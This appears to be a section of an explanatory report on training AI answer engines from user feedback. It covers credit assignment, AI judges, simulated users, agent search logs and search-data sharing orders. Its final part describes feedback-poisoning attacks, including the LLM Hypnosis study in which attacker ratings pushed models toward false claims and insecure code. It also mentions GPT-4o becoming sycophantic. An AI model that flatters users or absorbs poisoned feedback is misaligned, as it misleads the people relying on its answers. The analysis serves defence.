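The methods in the previous section mostly adjust the model that writes the answer. That model depends on the passages it receives, so training also has to improve how the answer engine splits a question into searches and ranks the pages it finds. Without clicks on individual pages, training has to rely on reactions to the finished text to identify which step caused a bad answer.

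### One wrong answer with three possible causes

Suppose someone who lands in Venice on a Sunday evening asks for the last train to Padua. The engine says 23:10, but on Sundays the last train leaves at 22:10. The error could have happened at any of three steps:

- The engine split the question badly. It searched for "last train Venice to Padua" and left out "Sunday".
- It missed a document. It searched for the Sunday train, but the railway's timetable ranked 40th, and the writing model received only a travel blog with weekday times.
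- It misread a document. The model received the right timetable and copied the time from the weekday column.

A thumbs-down looks the same in all three cases. Even a precise complaint, such as "That's the weekday time", would be true in all three.

Suppose the engine's developers know from past reviews that bad splitting spoils 5 answers in 100, missed documents spoil 15 and misreading spoils 5. If they blamed retrieval for every thumbs-down, they would be right 60% of the time, but they would learn nothing from the individual answer. When the model had misread the timetable, they would also penalize the retriever for finding the right page, making it less likely to find that page again.

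An engineer can locate the fault by correcting one step at a time. If adding "Sunday" to the search fixes the answer, the splitting was at fault. If it doesn't, the engineer can give the timetable directly to the writing model. If the model then answers 22:10, retrieval was at fault, and if it still answers 23:10, the model can't read the table. This takes only two extra runs, but the engineer has to know which page holds the right answer. Engineers used to get much of that information from clicks, without extra work.

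### Asking users to correct each step

Dai and colleagues propose getting this knowledge from users. Their system, NExT-Search, has a "User Debug Mode" that displays each stage of the search. A user could add "Sunday" to the query, mark the blog as unhelpful or correct the time in the answer. The engine would apply each correction immediately by reordering the pages or rewriting part of the answer. It would also store the correction and later use it to train the step it corrects.

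Most people won't want to inspect a search this way. For them, Dai and colleagues propose a "Shadow User Mode", in which a software agent learns from a person's profile and past searches and gives feedback for them. They also suggest a "Feedback Store" where people could share their corrections and possibly earn money from them.

Dai and colleagues call their work a perspective paper and report no experiment, so the paper can't show how many people would use the debug mode or whether users' corrections would improve retrieval.

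Even rare corrections could be valuable, because each one identifies a specific step. If users corrected one answer in 1,000, about the rate at which users of Meta's chatbot send hearts, an engine that answers 10 million questions a day would collect 10,000 corrections a day. These would come mainly from people with the time and knowledge to make them, and paying for corrections would change who takes part.

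Users can also judge only what the engine displays. Someone who sees the travel blog can mark it as unhelpful, but they may not know that the railway publishes a separate Sunday timetable. The debug mode would therefore be better for finding bad pages the engine retrieved than good pages it missed.

### Relevance labels from AI judges

A language model can grade pages without help from users. The engine uses the model to grade how well a page meets the need behind a query, then trains the retriever on that grade. Google already trains RankEmbed partly on grades from paid human raters, and a language model could supply far more grades. It can grade a page at rank 10,000 that no user has seen, and if it reads each page separately, the page's rank can't influence the grade.

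Developers need to compare the judge's grades with people's, and kappa is a better measure of agreement than the percentage of grades that match. If 80 of 100 retrieved pages are irrelevant, a judge that rejects every page agrees with an accurate human rater 80% of the time, but its kappa is zero.

Agreement between two models is even weaker evidence. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 nano label each search query by how it related to the previous one, for example as narrower or nearly identical. On a sample of 2,000 pairs, Gemini 3 Flash chose the same label 95.15% of the time. So the labels don't depend much on which of the two models assigns them, but both models could be making the same mistakes.

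A judge that does well on clear cases may still do badly on ordinary ones, like the model that checked revised answers for Don-Yehiya and colleagues. Developers should therefore test a relevance judge on a random sample of real queries, including rare ones.

Sometimes the query doesn't contain enough information for any judge to tell which results are relevant. In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, the privacy engineer Damien Desfontaines, who blogs as Ted, describes one of his own searches. He typed "grand prix", left the results after less than two seconds without clicking, and then typed "grand prix attack", a chess opening. He spent 1.5 seconds on a chess.com page and 37.8 seconds on a Reddit page, then opened a chess video and didn't come back.

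An AI judge given only the query "grand prix" would probably give high grades to pages about Formula 1. Those grades would be right for most people, but the query alone doesn't show that some want pages about chess. The judge might also have graded the chess.com page above the Reddit thread because chess.com is a specialist site. Clicks can reveal users' preferences because the people who click know what they were looking for.

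A developer who uses the same AI judge for training and evaluation can also easily miss the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly rates a popular blog as more reliable than the railway's timetable. The retriever learns to favour the blog, the writing model repeats it, and the judge gives the answer a high score. The scores improve while the answers get worse. Using a different model as the final judge helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake. A safer test would use questions that are kept out of training and whose answers people have checked.

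### Rewarding pages that improve the answer

Another approach is to grade a page by what it does for the answer. The engine asks the writing model the same question with and without a passage and measures the difference. If the correct answer is already known, the value of a passage could be

value = p(correct answer | question, passage) − p(correct answer | question)

Suppose the model has a 10% chance of answering "22:10" without any passage.

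| Passage given to the model | Chance of answering "22:10" | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Railway's Sunday timetable | 80% | +0.70 |
| General guide to Padua | 12% | +0.02 |
| Blog with weekday times | 2% | −0.08 |

The retriever then learns to rank the timetable first and the blog last. This label suits an answer engine better than a click does, because it gives the timetable full credit even if no reader opens it.

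The values are harder to interpret when several passages contain the same fact. Suppose the engine retrieves both the timetable and a page from the station that also lists 22:10. Removing either page leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that removes one page at a time gives both a value of zero. Testing each page on its own gives both 0.70, but ten copies of the timetable would also get 0.70 each, and the retriever could fill all its places with them. Testing every combination would avoid both problems, but with ten passages the model would have to answer the question 1,024 (2¹⁰) times.

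The labels also depend on the writing model. If it can already answer the question without help, even an excellent page adds nothing. If it can't read tables, the timetable gets a low value and the retriever learns to avoid timetables, so the credit assignment problem returns in another form. If a company later switched to a writing model that reads tables well, its retriever would still avoid timetables.

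Finally, the method needs a way to score the answer. Questions with known answers are easy to score, but they tend to be simpler and more stable than the questions people ask. For other questions, the engine could use predicted user satisfaction or an AI judge, though the judge may miss real corrections. Satisfaction would be a poor choice, because users can rarely tell whether an answer is faithful to its sources. A retriever trained on satisfaction could learn to supply pages that lead to pleasing answers, whether or not those pages are accurate.

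### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person with a particular goal. It could ask for a trip to Padua, reject a hotel as too expensive and ask for another, and do this thousands of times overnight. Dai and colleagues' shadow mode would need such a simulator for each person.

*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) reports that current simulators tend to behave like one generic user. If 60% of travellers prefer a cheap hotel and 40% prefer a quiet one, a simulator that always plays the typical traveller would choose the cheap hotel in every search, and the retriever would learn to rank hotels as if nobody wanted a quiet one.

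Mehri and colleagues tried to make simulators imitate particular people. A model read a conversation between a user and an assistant and wrote a description of what the user wanted and how they behaved. A simulator then used the description to play that user in a new conversation. A judge compared the two conversations and scored their similarity from 1 to 10.

The average score was 3.41 with the initial descriptions. The model then revised each description using comments on how the simulation had differed from the real conversation. One round of comments raised the score to 4.93, and ten rounds raised it to 6.10, with little gain after the sixth. Running three simulations and keeping the best produced higher scores, peaking at 7.07.

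These scores are probably better than an answer engine could expect. The simulator had a description of the conversation it was trying to reproduce. The test data included only conversations in which the user wrote at least four messages, so it left out people who ask one question and leave, whose opinions an answer engine most needs to guess. GPT-5.4 mini played both the user and the assistant and also judged the likeness, although Mehri and colleagues checked its judgements against people's preferences.

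The study tested how people talk to an assistant. It didn't test simulators as judges of search results, and a more lifelike simulator wouldn't always be more useful for that task. The traveller who asked about the last train didn't know the right time, so a perfect imitation would also accept 23:10. Simulated users can help train an engine to recognise what people want and how they ask for it, but labelling a timetable as correct requires a reliable source that the simulated user doesn't have.

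### Search agents in place of searchers

When an answer engine or research assistant searches several times for one question, a language model does the searching. These agents now produce large logs. Ning and colleagues studied 14.44 million requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a free search service for researchers, between June and December 2025, and grouped them into 3.97 million sessions.

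An agent receives the text of the results directly, so it doesn't click. The log contains its queries, the settings it used and the time of each request, but not which documents it found useful. Ning and colleagues therefore looked for traces of the documents in the agent's later queries. For each new query, they calculated

share of adopted terms = new terms that appear in documents already retrieved / all new terms

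Suppose an agent searches for "SIGIR 2025 location", retrieves a page that mentions Padua, and then searches for "Padua train Venice". If the page contained "Padua" but not "train" or "Venice", the share of the second query's words that appeared in it is 1/3. The average share across the analysed sessions was 54%.

This could give a retriever a signal similar to a click, since a page that supplies the next search term was probably of some use. But the match doesn't prove that the agent took the word from the page. The conference's location may already have been in the model's training data. Several retrieved pages may also contain the same word, and fact-seeking agents requested an average of 7.7 documents per query, so it may be unclear which page supplied it. A misleading page can supply search terms too. Ning and colleagues suggest using their findings to decide when an agent should stop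 searching and what it should remember, but they did not train a retriever on them.

Rewritten queries are another possible signal. When a person rewords a search, that is weak evidence that the results were poor, and it may be even weaker evidence when an agent does it. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found that agents changed their queries in nearly identical ways across different retrieval systems, which suggests that they rewrite queries in much the same way whether the results are good or bad. The agents also often repeated earlier queries, probably because they were stuck in a loop. Ning and colleagues found similar repetition, which increased as fact-seeking sessions went on.

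The DeepResearchGym log is also less varied than its size suggests. All the requests came from 558 internet addresses, about 26,000 each on average, and 2.49 million of them arrived in a single week. One address can serve many people, and the queries covered a wide range of subjects, but a few research groups running the same agent could still strongly affect the patterns in the log. The service searches fixed copies of the web, so its log contains no evidence about how well a retriever finds new pages.

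A company that runs both the search engine and the agent can record much more, including which passages the agent quoted in its answer. Counting a quotation as a click would produce a label for nearly every search. But a quotation, like an AI judge's grade, reflects a model's assessment of a page, so this would train the retriever to favor pages the writing model tends to quote. A page that the model wrongly treated as reliable would keep rising in the ranking.

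### How much more click data helps

An answer engine that needs evidence from people could use clicks from a search engine that still gets them. Google has by far the most. Users in the United States enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, according to court findings cited in *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* (Rijo, 2026).

The value of nine times more data depends on how common the query is. Suppose 60% of the people who search for a phrase prefer page A and 40% prefer page B, and each search produces one click with no position bias. After 5 searches, an engine that ranks by clicks would put the wrong page first 32% of the time. After 45 searches, it would do so about 9% of the time. After 5,000 searches, it would almost never make this mistake, so nine times more data would make almost no difference.

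Much of Google's advantage is in phrases that its rivals never receive. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, quotes figures from the US antitrust trial on 3.7 million different phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing within seven days. People searched for 93% of these phrases only on Google, 4% only on Bing, and 3% on both. Google also reports that 15% of the queries it receives each day are new to it.

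These figures measure how many queries an engine sees, not how well it ranks pages. Some of the phrases Bing missed must have been misspellings or close variants of phrases it knew, and it may have answered others well without any clicks. Ted, who advised the European Commission on its data-sharing order, argues that clever engineering can't make up for having far less data, and that failing on even 10% of queries can make an engine unacceptable. He gives no measurement of how much ranking improves as data increases.

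RankEmbed succeeded with a hundredth of the data used to train earlier models, which is some evidence that adding training data brings diminishing returns. Such a model can apply what it learns from one query to another. A rival building a similar model might therefore find a varied sample of rare queries more useful than many more clicks on common ones. If so, the choice of queries Google must share may matter more than the number.

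### What Google must share in Europe

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to offer other search engines anonymised data on queries, rankings, views and clicks. Google has offered a dataset since March 2024, but hardly anyone wanted it. According to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), this was because Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text within 13 months, and because the data were on average 4.5 months old when they arrived.

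According to Rijo, a counterproposal co-written by a DuckDuckGo engineer estimated that this rule removed more than 99% of distinct queries and about 42% of all searches. The remaining queries were the common ones, which rivals needed the least help with.

On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to use a different method. Mainly, Google now has to check the separate words in a query, as well as names, addresses and similar details. According to Ted, it removes a query if fewer than 50 people have searched for one of these parts in the past year. "Last train Venice Padua Sunday" can stay in the data even if only one person ever typed it, because each word is common. A query containing an error code that 12 people have searched for would disappear.

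Google must also remove the longest 5% of queries in each language. It replaces the user's location with a large region, and at least 1,000 signed-in users must share each remaining record's combination of location, device type and language.

The rules break up most search sessions so that nobody can combine a person's queries into a profile, but they keep up to three successive queries together if each one extends the one before. Ted's move from "grand prix" to "grand prix attack" would qualify if he typed the second query on the results page. Google would replace the 37.8 seconds he spent on Reddit with a range, but a rival could still learn that "grand prix" sometimes refers to chess. If he had typed "chess openings" instead, the data would not link the two queries.

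AI companies can qualify to receive data if their chatbots search the web. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that a service needs at least 50,000 average monthly users in the EU and must either have operated there for two years or belong to a newer company with more than €50 million in investment. Recipients must pass an independent audit before they get any data and every year afterward.

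They may use the data to improve how they interpret queries, choose pages to index, and retrieve and rank results, but not to train general-purpose AI models. For example, if OpenAI qualified, it could train the retriever behind ChatGPT search on the data, but not the GPT model that writes the answer. So the data would help with the first two faults in the train example, but not with the misread timetable.

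Google had until November 2026 to complete the dataset and has until January 2027 to announce final prices and begin sharing. The price covers Google's extra costs plus a limited return. According to Rijo, DuckDuckGo's policy manager told a podcast that no outside auditor will check the costs and filters Google reports, so rivals could pay more for less useful data. Google objects to the order, which its president of global affairs said would expose Europeans' private searches "without adequate anonymization", according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026).

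### What Google must share in the United States

The American order in the antitrust case described at the start requires Google to share parts of its search index and some user data with "Qualified Competitors", as Sharma (2026) explains in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*.

AI companies can also qualify under the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (December 2025), which covers AI products if one of their main functions is to answer questions on a wide range of topics using public information. A company must show, and again every year, that it meets data security standards, poses no risk to national security and plans to invest and compete with Google. The court expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to do this without difficulty.

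Many details were still open in 2026. A Technical Committee advises on how often Google must release user data, what the licences should contain and which companies qualify, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May. Earlier that month, the judge refused to suspend the data sharing during Google's appeal, partly because the sharing was still months away and it was unclear what harm it might cause. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) notes that Google may ask again.

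Google has since told the court that the government's proposed measures go beyond the original order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Both sides have appealed and asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). A ruling could change or remove the duty to share.

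The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, argues that the court cut back the plaintiffs' data-sharing proposals so much that they may not work. An AI company that operates in both the US and Europe may therefore get more useful click data from Europe, although it will learn less from European searches about what Americans look for.

### Why borrowed logs lose value

Click logs age because the web and people's interests change. Under the European rules, Google must wait at least seven days before it shares a query. This is much shorter than the old average delay of 4.5 months, but still too slow for a question about a rail strike that began yesterday. Recipients must also delete the data after 13 months, and each can receive new data for at most five years.

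The decline in clicking makes the problem worse. If AI Overviews appeared on 80% of searches, about twice the share in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, and had the same effect on each, they would reduce total clicks by about 30% instead of 15%. A rival would receive as many queries as before, but fewer would come with evidence of which page was useful.

The missing clicks can also mislead a rival. If Google's overview gives the time of the last train, hardly anyone will click the timetable, and a retriever trained on the log may learn to treat the timetable as a poor result. To avoid this, the rival would need to know that an overview appeared and what it contained.

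Older logs avoid this problem because their clicks predate overviews, but they don't cover newer pages and events. They are most useful for things that change slowly, such as the different meanings of "grand prix".

Borrowed logs may also contain too few of the queries that answer engines use. In Ning and colleagues' data, agents' queries averaged 7.6 words for facts and 12.7 words for questions that required reasoning. The European rules remove the longest queries because they are more likely to contain private information, so data will be scarcest for the long, detailed questions that people and agents ask answer engines.

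## How outsiders can fake each signal

Anyone can send an answer engine a click, a rating or a message, so a site owner, competitor or prankster can supply false feedback to change what it shows others. The training process treats this feedback like any other. This differs from reward hacking, in which the model itself exploits its reward. Search engines have had to deal with false clicks for about twenty years.

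### Click fraud in search

Click fraud is best documented in advertising, where every click costs the advertiser money. Companies can drain a rival's budget by clicking its adverts, and sites that host adverts can earn money from fake clicks. *A Large-scale Study of Automated Web Search Traffic* (Buehrer, Stokes and Chellapilla, 2008) cites one estimate that 28.3% of clicks on search adverts in late 2007 were fraudulent, and other reports that put the figure closer to 6%. Advertisers can at least check whether clicks lead to sales. A site owner can just as easily program a bot to click unpaid results, where no such check exists.

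Buehrer and colleagues studied about 100 million requests that a large search engine received on 7 August 2007. One "user" searched for the same terms 1,892 times that day and clicked a result 1,874 times. Another sent 428 requests from 38 cities in four hours. Most bots weren't trying to change the ranking. One, for example, made about 4,500 queries in a day, apparently to check where particular pages ranked.

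The researchers proposed two kinds of clues for filtering such traffic. Some rely on people's physical limits, such as how many queries they can type in ten seconds or how many cities they can be in at once. Others rely on habits that are unusual in people, such as searching in alphabetical order or at regular intervals.

These clues are less useful against an operator who controls many computers. Buehrer and colleagues describe Clickbot.A, a program that ran on more than 100,000 machines, each clicking at most twenty items. A person and a bot can also share a machine. One user ID sent 6,534 queries but clicked only four times, all during the first few queries, which looked like ordinary shopping. Discarding everything from that ID would also discard a real person's clicks.

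The Russian search engine Yandex penalises websites that benefit from faked user activity. Its policy, *Imitation of user actions*, covers both software that fakes visits and people recruited to search for something and click a particular link. According to the trade site Russian Search News, a site's lower ranking typically lasts 8 to 12 months, even after the faking stops, and many site owners have complained of unjust penalties. The penalty could also give a dishonest company a reason to buy fake visits to a competitor's site.

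There is little public evidence of how much fake clicks change rankings. *Why Artificially Boosting Behavioral Factors Fails* (Weber, 2025) describes a 2022 test in which a freight company's marketers used bots to push its site up Yandex's results for 32 search terms. Daily visits rose from 5–10 to about 40, but the gains vanished after four days. This is one marketing article about one small site, and some of the extra visits may have come from the bots.

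One reason Google gives for not simply predicting clicks is that they are "easily manipulated", according to notes of a call published as an antitrust exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Search Engine Land's *Former Googler* reports that Google also told staff not to discuss its use of clicks. A reporter at the trial thought this was to avoid suggesting that marketers could manipulate the results, but said their notes on that point were poor.

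### When false feedback changes the answer

A fake click on a search result mainly affects one page's rank for one query, and users can still see the other results. A fake rating or follow-up message can change the model that writes the answers, which can affect its answers to questions the attacker never asked.

One message can also convey more than one click. Suppose an engine correctly says that the last Sunday train from Venice to Padua leaves at 22:10. A fake click on a travel blog is one vote for that blog, while the reply "No, it leaves at 23:10" gives the model a specific wrong answer. A method that learns from the wording of replies could make the model more likely to give the false time when answering similar questions.

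In an early case, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because interactions with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets, according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025). Other people may not intend to affect anyone else, like the users in Liu and colleagues' data who praised a model for breaking its safety rules.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested what an attacker could do as an ordinary user, with only prompts and thumbs ratings. They simulated the attacker's feedback, mixed it with feedback from other sources and trained two small open models on the mix, each with 7 billion parameters. Most of the training sets had 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker.

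The attack worked well when the model had to choose between two answers. The model chose a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time before training and up to 65% of the time afterwards. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. General ability scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would miss the problem.

Results were mixed on open-ended questions, which are closer to what people ask an answer engine. The model wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions. But it kept its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news, even when the attacker supplied 40% of the training examples. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, false content appeared in 16% of answers. It therefore seems easier to reinforce a model's existing bad habits than to teach it a new falsehood.

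The experiment differs from a commercial service in several ways. If a company trained on a million ratings, an attacker would need to supply 100,000 of them to reach the same 10% share. The company might filter the ratings before training, and Hillel and colleagues couldn't test commercial safeguards. An answer engine also gives its model retrieved pages, which could contradict a false claim.

Honest ratings may dilute an attack less than one would expect. In the multiple-choice tests, success depended mainly on the number of false examples rather than their share, and it remained high with 10,000 honest examples in the mix. Honest ratings on other subjects don't contradict the false claim. The experiment doesn't show whether the pattern would hold with millions of ratings. Rando and Tramèr had also corrupted reward models in earlier work, but *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against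 Large Language Models* (2025) notes that their attack needed a "possibly impractical" amount of false data.

### Automated visitors with no intent to deceive

Much of the web's traffic now comes from software. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts the automated share at 53% in 2025, up from 51% in 2024. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, classed 57.5% of webpage requests as automated in June 2026, according to *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The figures differ partly because there is no standard way to measure bots and no company can observe the whole web. At the end of September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reported that the share was still above half and that AI agents were its fastest-growing part.

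These figures count visits to websites, and many of those visits come from crawlers that only download pages. The figures therefore don't mean that bots produce half of an engine's feedback. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) tested three widely used crawlers, and none ran the scripts that record clicks and scrolling, so a log built from such scripts would leave these crawlers out.

AI browsing agents are harder to exclude because they open pages in a real browser, scroll and click. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* cites figures from the security company HUMAN showing that these agents made up only about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025. But Osmonbekov reports that their traffic had grown about 80-fold in a year.

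Agents can produce a large share of clicks even when they make a small share of searches. Suppose agents make 50 of 1,000 searches and open three results each time, while people click one result in 30% of their searches. The agents produce 150 clicks and the people 285, so about a third of all clicks come from agents.

The usual ways of interpreting behaviour then fail. An agent might read the railway's timetable in two seconds, find the right train and leave, which looks like dissatisfaction. Another might keep the page open for a minute while its model computes the next step, which looks like careful reading. An agent set to check train times every morning looks like a loyal user. All three agents are doing legitimate work for a person, but the logs don't show whether that person was satisfied.

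*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students on a test website. An agent's browser details and network address often look like a person's, but its behaviour differs. Some agents paste text instead of typing it, or jump to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on browser details and behaviour detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. The paper warns that future agents may behave more like people.

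Filters also discard real people's searches. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly obstructed 7% to 15% of real traffic. If a filter wrongly discarded 10% of the searches made by people in the example above, it would lose 95 of 950, which is more than the 50 searches made by agents. These errors might particularly affect people who navigate by keyboard or use software to help them type.

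### What each signal costs to fake

No public price list exists for fake feedback to answer engines, but social media prices provide a rough guide. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) received about 99,000 fake comments, likes, shares and views for €252, or about a quarter of a euro cent each. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that the text-message check needed to open an account cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID.

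| Signal | Cost of faking it | What it could gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source click | Low, using software or recruited people | A better rank for one page | Evidence from search for the methods, but only Weber's weak test for the gain |
| Time on screen | Very low, by leaving an answer open | Little control over what the model learns | Reasoning |
| Follow-up message | Low, since a language model can write it | A chance to specify a false fact | Reasoning |
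| Copy event | Very low, using a script | Credit for an answer or the page it cites | Reasoning |
| Rating | Probably cents or less | A change in what the model tells everyone | Evidence from social media for the cost and from small models for the gain |
| Return visit | Higher, because accounts must last for weeks | Little, because it doesn't favour any particular answer | Reasoning |

Source clicks are especially vulnerable to faking because real ones are so rare. Return visits are the safest signal, at least in an A/B test, because an attacker usually can't choose which version each fake account sees. Random assignment therefore splits the fake accounts about equally between the two versions.

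Outsiders get the most for their money by faking ratings and follow-up messages. But these signals are also the most useful for learning what was wrong with an answer, so developers would lose a lot by ignoring them.

### Defences and the complaints they lose

The simplest defence is to limit each user's influence. If the engine counts only one rating per account on a subject, a person who sends 200 has no more influence than someone who sends one. At the US price, opening 1,000 accounts to get around this limit would cost about $260 in text-message checks. The limit also applies to honest experts, so a railway employee who corrects 50 different train times may have no more influence than someone who corrects one.

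An engine can also ignore new accounts until they have a history of ordinary use. This slows an attack and gives the engine time to find fake accounts. But some sellers offer existing accounts, so the rule raises the price of accounts without stopping their sale. It also excludes people who try the product, get a bad answer, complain once and never return.

Removing fake accounts later doesn't undo all the damage. In the social media test, the Russian network VKontakte removed 96% of the fake accounts within five weeks, but about 70% of the fake activity was still online after four weeks. A model can likewise keep the effects of false ratings after the company deletes the accounts that sent them. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, a company could update its model about 168 times in five weeks. To reverse the effects, it would need saved earlier versions of the model and a record of which ratings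 went into each update.

Requiring many accounts to agree prevents any one account from changing an answer, but it works badly for errors that few users notice. Suppose the engine gives the wrong Sunday train time to 1,000 people, and the five who know the timetable all complain. An engine that acts only when 20 accounts agree would ignore them, yet an attacker could get 20 accounts through text-message checks for about $5. Raising the threshold to 200 accounts would cost the attacker only about $47 more, and the engine would then ignore every correct complaint made by fewer than 200 people. No threshold above one can work for a question that only one person asks.

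Agreement among users also doesn't prove that a correction is right, because hundreds of people who share a misconception may honestly "correct" an accurate answer. Honest ratings similarly helped make GPT-4o more sycophantic.

Human reviewers can examine sudden changes, such as a surge of complaints about one subject or a new model version that answers an old question differently. But real events cause surges too. If a railway changes its timetable, hundreds of users may report the same new time on the same day, and holding their corrections for review would keep the old answer in use. An attacker could also spread false feedback over several months to stay below the level that triggers a review. Reviewers can't test every fact a model might have learned.

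Yandex says it cross-checks many kinds of signals when it looks for dishonest businesses, so that fake complaints about competitors have less effect. An answer engine could similarly treat a complaint as a reason to check an answer, rather than as a vote on what the answer should be. If one new user says the last Sunday train leaves at 22:10, the engine can consult the railway's timetable and correct the answer without waiting for 19 others to agree.

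Checking complaints against the timetable preserves some of the rare correct ones, because the evidence no longer depends on the user's history. It takes more work than counting votes and requires a source that the attacker doesn't control. No such source can settle a complaint that an answer was confusing or gave poor advice about a personal problem.
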